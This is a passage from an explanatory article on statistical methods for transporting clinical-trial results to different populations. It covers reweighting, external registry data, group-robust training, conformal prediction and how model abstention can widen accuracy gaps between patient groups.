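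| DAPT: change in moderate or severe bleeding, in points | 0.89 (0.33 to 1.51) | 1.15 (−0.08 to 2.45) |
| SLAM DUNC, depression care: change in depression score | −3.6 (−5.9 to −1.3) | −2.4 (−6.1 to 1.3) |

The intervals are wider in every row, as expected from the loss of effective sample size. In the DAPT trial, longer treatment prevented slightly more than one clot in a stent for each extra bleed. After reweighting to a registry of older and sicker patients, the estimate was about one clot prevented for every three extra bleeds. If that estimate is right, it could change a doctor's decision.

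These figures are predictions, and researchers can check them only if they know what the treatment did in the target population. Eleven of the 20 studies in the review by Manke-Reimers and colleagues had at least some treatment and outcome data from the target population, and six of those compared the transported effect with the one observed there.

Wang and colleagues describe an encouraging partial check. Young adults with recent-onset schizophrenia who took oral drugs in a trial averaged 0.43 psychiatric hospital admissions over 18 months. A thousand similar patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, averaged 0.83. Adjusting the trial to resemble the Medicaid patients raised the trial average to 0.80. But the standard error was 0.37, so the data were also compatible with a much worse match. The check also tested only the outcome under usual treatment,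 not the effect of a new treatment.

Virkud, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2025), in *Clarifying contradictions*, ran a harder test. Two trials with the same protocol gave a hormone, 17OHP-C, to women who had previously had a premature baby. In the first trial, in the United States, the hormone cut the rate of preterm birth by 18.6 percentage points. The second trial, mostly in Eastern Europe, showed no benefit, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug. The women in the first trial were at much higher risk: 55 percent of the placebo group had preterm births, compared with 22 percent in the second. If differences in measured characteristics explained the conflict, transporting each result to the other trial's population should have reproduced the other trial's result.

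| Direction | Transported effect | Effect observed there |
|---|---|---|
| First trial to second | −18.6 points (−55.9 to 8.8) | 1.2 points (−3.0 to 5.3) |
| Second trial to first | 5.2 points (−17.3 to 18.1) | −18.6 points (−28.2 to −9.2) |

Neither transported estimate came close to the observed effect, even though Virkud and colleagues used a doubly robust method with flexible machine-learning models and adjusted for ten characteristics, including earlier preterm births, race and smoking. They suspect an unmeasured effect modifier. However, the intervals are so wide that the estimate in the first row could still agree with the observed effect. Assuming a constant risk ratio wouldn't have helped. The first trial's ratio of 0.66 would have predicted a fall of about 7 points in the second, which is outside the range the second trial allows. Alternatively, the first trial may have overstated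 the benefit, since its investigators stopped it early because the results looked good, and trials stopped for this reason tend to exaggerate benefits. In that case, there may have been little real difference between the populations to explain.

One pair of trials can't show how often transport fails. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) used two large projects in which laboratories around the world had repeated the same psychology experiments, giving 680 studies at 65 sites. They predicted each site's result from another's, adjusting for characteristics such as age, sex, education and politics, and calculated ranges that should have contained the real result 95 percent of the time but did so less often. In some cases the adjusted ranges did worse than ranges that ignored the differences between sites, because adjustment made the predictions look more certain than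 they were. This closely resembles the overconfidence in the case of the 85-year-old, but it arose in a standard statistical method without a language model.

*Is it who you are or where you are?* (2021) came to a similar conclusion about American programmes that helped people on welfare find work. By Jin and colleagues' account, differences between sites in who took part explained less than 10 percent of the variation in the programmes' effects. How each site ran its programme probably mattered more. The frequency of blood tests may have been a difference of this kind between the spironolactone patients in Ontario and Tayside, and adjusting for age or kidney function would not have captured it.

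Jin and colleagues also found that when two sites differed more in their measured characteristics, the unexplained difference in their results tended to be larger too. Measured in standard deviations, it was usually no bigger than the measured difference. Researchers can therefore widen their ranges in proportion to the measured difference between populations, and ranges widened this way contained the real results about as often as they should. But the laboratories were trying to copy one another. Eligibility rules create differences in who is recruited, as when one study enrols students and the next only middle-aged people, and Jin and colleagues caution that the pattern may not hold across such differences.

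### Adding data on patients outside the trial

If a trial has too few old people, researchers can add some from hospital records or insurance claims. Yang, Gamalo and Fu (2025), in *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML*, describe how much this can improve precision. In a subgroup of a lung-cancer trial, treatment appeared to lower three-year mortality by 9.4 percentage points, but the interval ran from a fall of 20.2 points to a rise of 1.5. Adding patients from a national cancer registry changed the estimate to a fall of 7.6 points, with an interval from 3.7 to 11.5. The investigators would have needed nearly eight times as many participants to narrow the interval that much by recruitment alone.

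Doctors chose the registry patients' treatments, so the comparison may be confounded by indication. The lung-cancer analysis addressed this by testing whether the registry data were compatible with the trial before using them. That test is impossible for a group the trial excluded, because there are no randomised patients from that group to compare with.

Researchers can at least test whether a set of records gives the right answer for patients who were eligible for a trial. Freemantle and colleagues did this for spironolactone, with discouraging results. Results have been better for other drugs and records. Yang and colleagues cite RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that used American insurance claims to imitate 32 trials. The correlation between the imitated and real results was 0.82 overall, 0.93 where the claims data allowed a close imitation of the trial, and 0.53 where they didn't. Agreement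 among eligible patients doesn't guarantee a correct answer for excluded patients, since doctors may choose treatments differently for the frail.

Yang and colleagues conclude that where a randomised trial is feasible and ethical, a transported result can support a decision but shouldn't be the main evidence for it. Even when it is used only as supporting evidence, researchers should fix the assumptions and sensitivity analysis in advance. They add that AI can improve measurement and modelling but "cannot repair a flawed design".

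### Reweighting groups when training a model

The same remedies exist for machine-learning models under other names. A developer who knows that 70 percent of a hospital's patients are old can give old patients more weight in training. If the model has to make one prediction for everyone, the reweighting changes that prediction from 8.8 to 5.8, as in the trial. When the developer doesn't know what the mix will be, they can instead minimise the error for whichever group the model serves worst, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation. In the example, this gives a prediction of 7, which is 3 points off for both groups.

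This method treats noisy groups in the opposite way from precision weighting. Suppose individual results have a variance of 1 among the young and 25 among the old. For a shared prediction *m*, the two groups' expected squared errors are

(10 − *m*)² + 1 and (4 − *m*)² + 25.

They are equal when *m* is 5, so the noise in the old group's results pulls the shared prediction towards that group. Precision weighting would have pulled it towards 10. A developer who uses worst-group training therefore needs to know whether a group's error is high because the model fits that group poorly or because the group's outcomes are unpredictable. In the second case, training may reduce accuracy for everyone else to try to lower an error that it can't remove.

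Reweighting has less effect on a network large enough to fit every training example perfectly, because once all its training errors are zero, multiplying them by weights changes nothing.

### Prediction sets that allow for a different population

A developer can also attach a range to a prediction instead of correcting it. In conformal prediction, the developer runs a finished model on people whose outcomes are known and makes the range wide enough to include the outcomes of, say, 90 percent of them. The range will then include the outcomes of about 90 percent of new people from the same population, even if the model is poor.

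That guarantee fails when the population changes. Suppose the range covers 95 percent of young people and 70 percent of old people. In a test group that is 80 percent young, coverage is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 percent. At the clinic, where 70 percent of patients are old, it is 77.5 percent. Weighting the test group's errors by 0.375 for young people and 3.5 for old people, as in the trial, widens the range until it covers 90 percent of the clinic's patients. That figure is an average across both groups, and coverage may remain lower for old people than for young ones.

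If the test group contains no old people, the correct weights imply an unlimited range for an old patient. That range is useless for choosing a dose, but it accurately reflects the lack of evidence about old patients. In practice, developers estimate the weights with another model, which may extrapolate and produce a finite range. The method also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations. The replication studies that Jin and colleagues examined violated a similar assumption, although the laboratories had tried to run identical experiments.

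### When abstaining widens the gap

A model can also decline to answer when its confidence is low and leave the case to a person. This can widen the differences between groups, although it seems like a safeguard for unusual patients. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstaining often raises accuracy more for groups the model already serves well, and can lower it for the others.

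Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about young patients and 1,000 about old ones, then withholds the answers in which it has least confidence. Abstaining in this way raises accuracy only if the model withholds a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers at first | 900 and 100 | 700 and 300 |
| Right and wrong answers withheld | 100 and 60 | 340 and 60 |
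| Accuracy at first | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the remaining answers | 95% | 60% |

The model learned a rule from young patients that works poorly for old ones, so it makes many of its errors about old patients with high confidence. Having it abstain when its confidence is low removes nearly half of its right answers about old patients but only a fifth of its wrong ones. The accuracy gap between young and old patients grows from 20 points to 35, and old patients also get fewer answers.

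*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups, so decisions about these people are more often made without the model's help. Du and colleagues found a gap of this kind in their 2026 tests, where the cutoffs that restored accuracy let through far fewer answers in Tamil than in English. Whether losing the model's help harms people depends on how good the unaided decision is. An experienced geriatrician may do better without the model, while a hurried doctor may not.

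*Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, a 2023 survey, reports that a model's accuracy on each group when it answers every case strongly predicts how unequal the results will be when it can abstain. The survey describes worst-group training as a way to reduce this inequality, because abstention has a smaller gap to widen when the model starts with similar accuracy on every group.

### The labels these methods need

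Some of these methods require a developer to know which group each example belongs to.

| Method | Information needed | If a group is absent from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group training | Each training example's group | Has no effect on that group |
| Weighted prediction sets | Characteristics of people in both populations, but no group labels | Unlimited range, or an unreliable one |
| A separate confidence cutoff for each group | The group of each test case and each new case | Nobody can set the cutoff |
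| One confidence cutoff for everyone | None, though checking for gaps requires groups | Depends on how confident the model happens to be |

Hospital records usually include age and diagnoses, so developers of prediction models can often use any of these methods. Text collected from the web rarely has labels for the kind of patient it describes. Source tags identify only the website, and one medical site may cover both healthy adults and frail ones. A developer could use software to guess the patients' age and health from each page, but this wouldn't work for the many articles that never mention them.

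Labelling a few hundred medical test questions by type of patient would be easier, and Du and colleagues used about that many to set each language's new cutoff. But nobody knows how large the blood-pressure drug's effect is for the 85-year-old, so examiners could mark a model only on whether it recognised that the trial had left out such patients.
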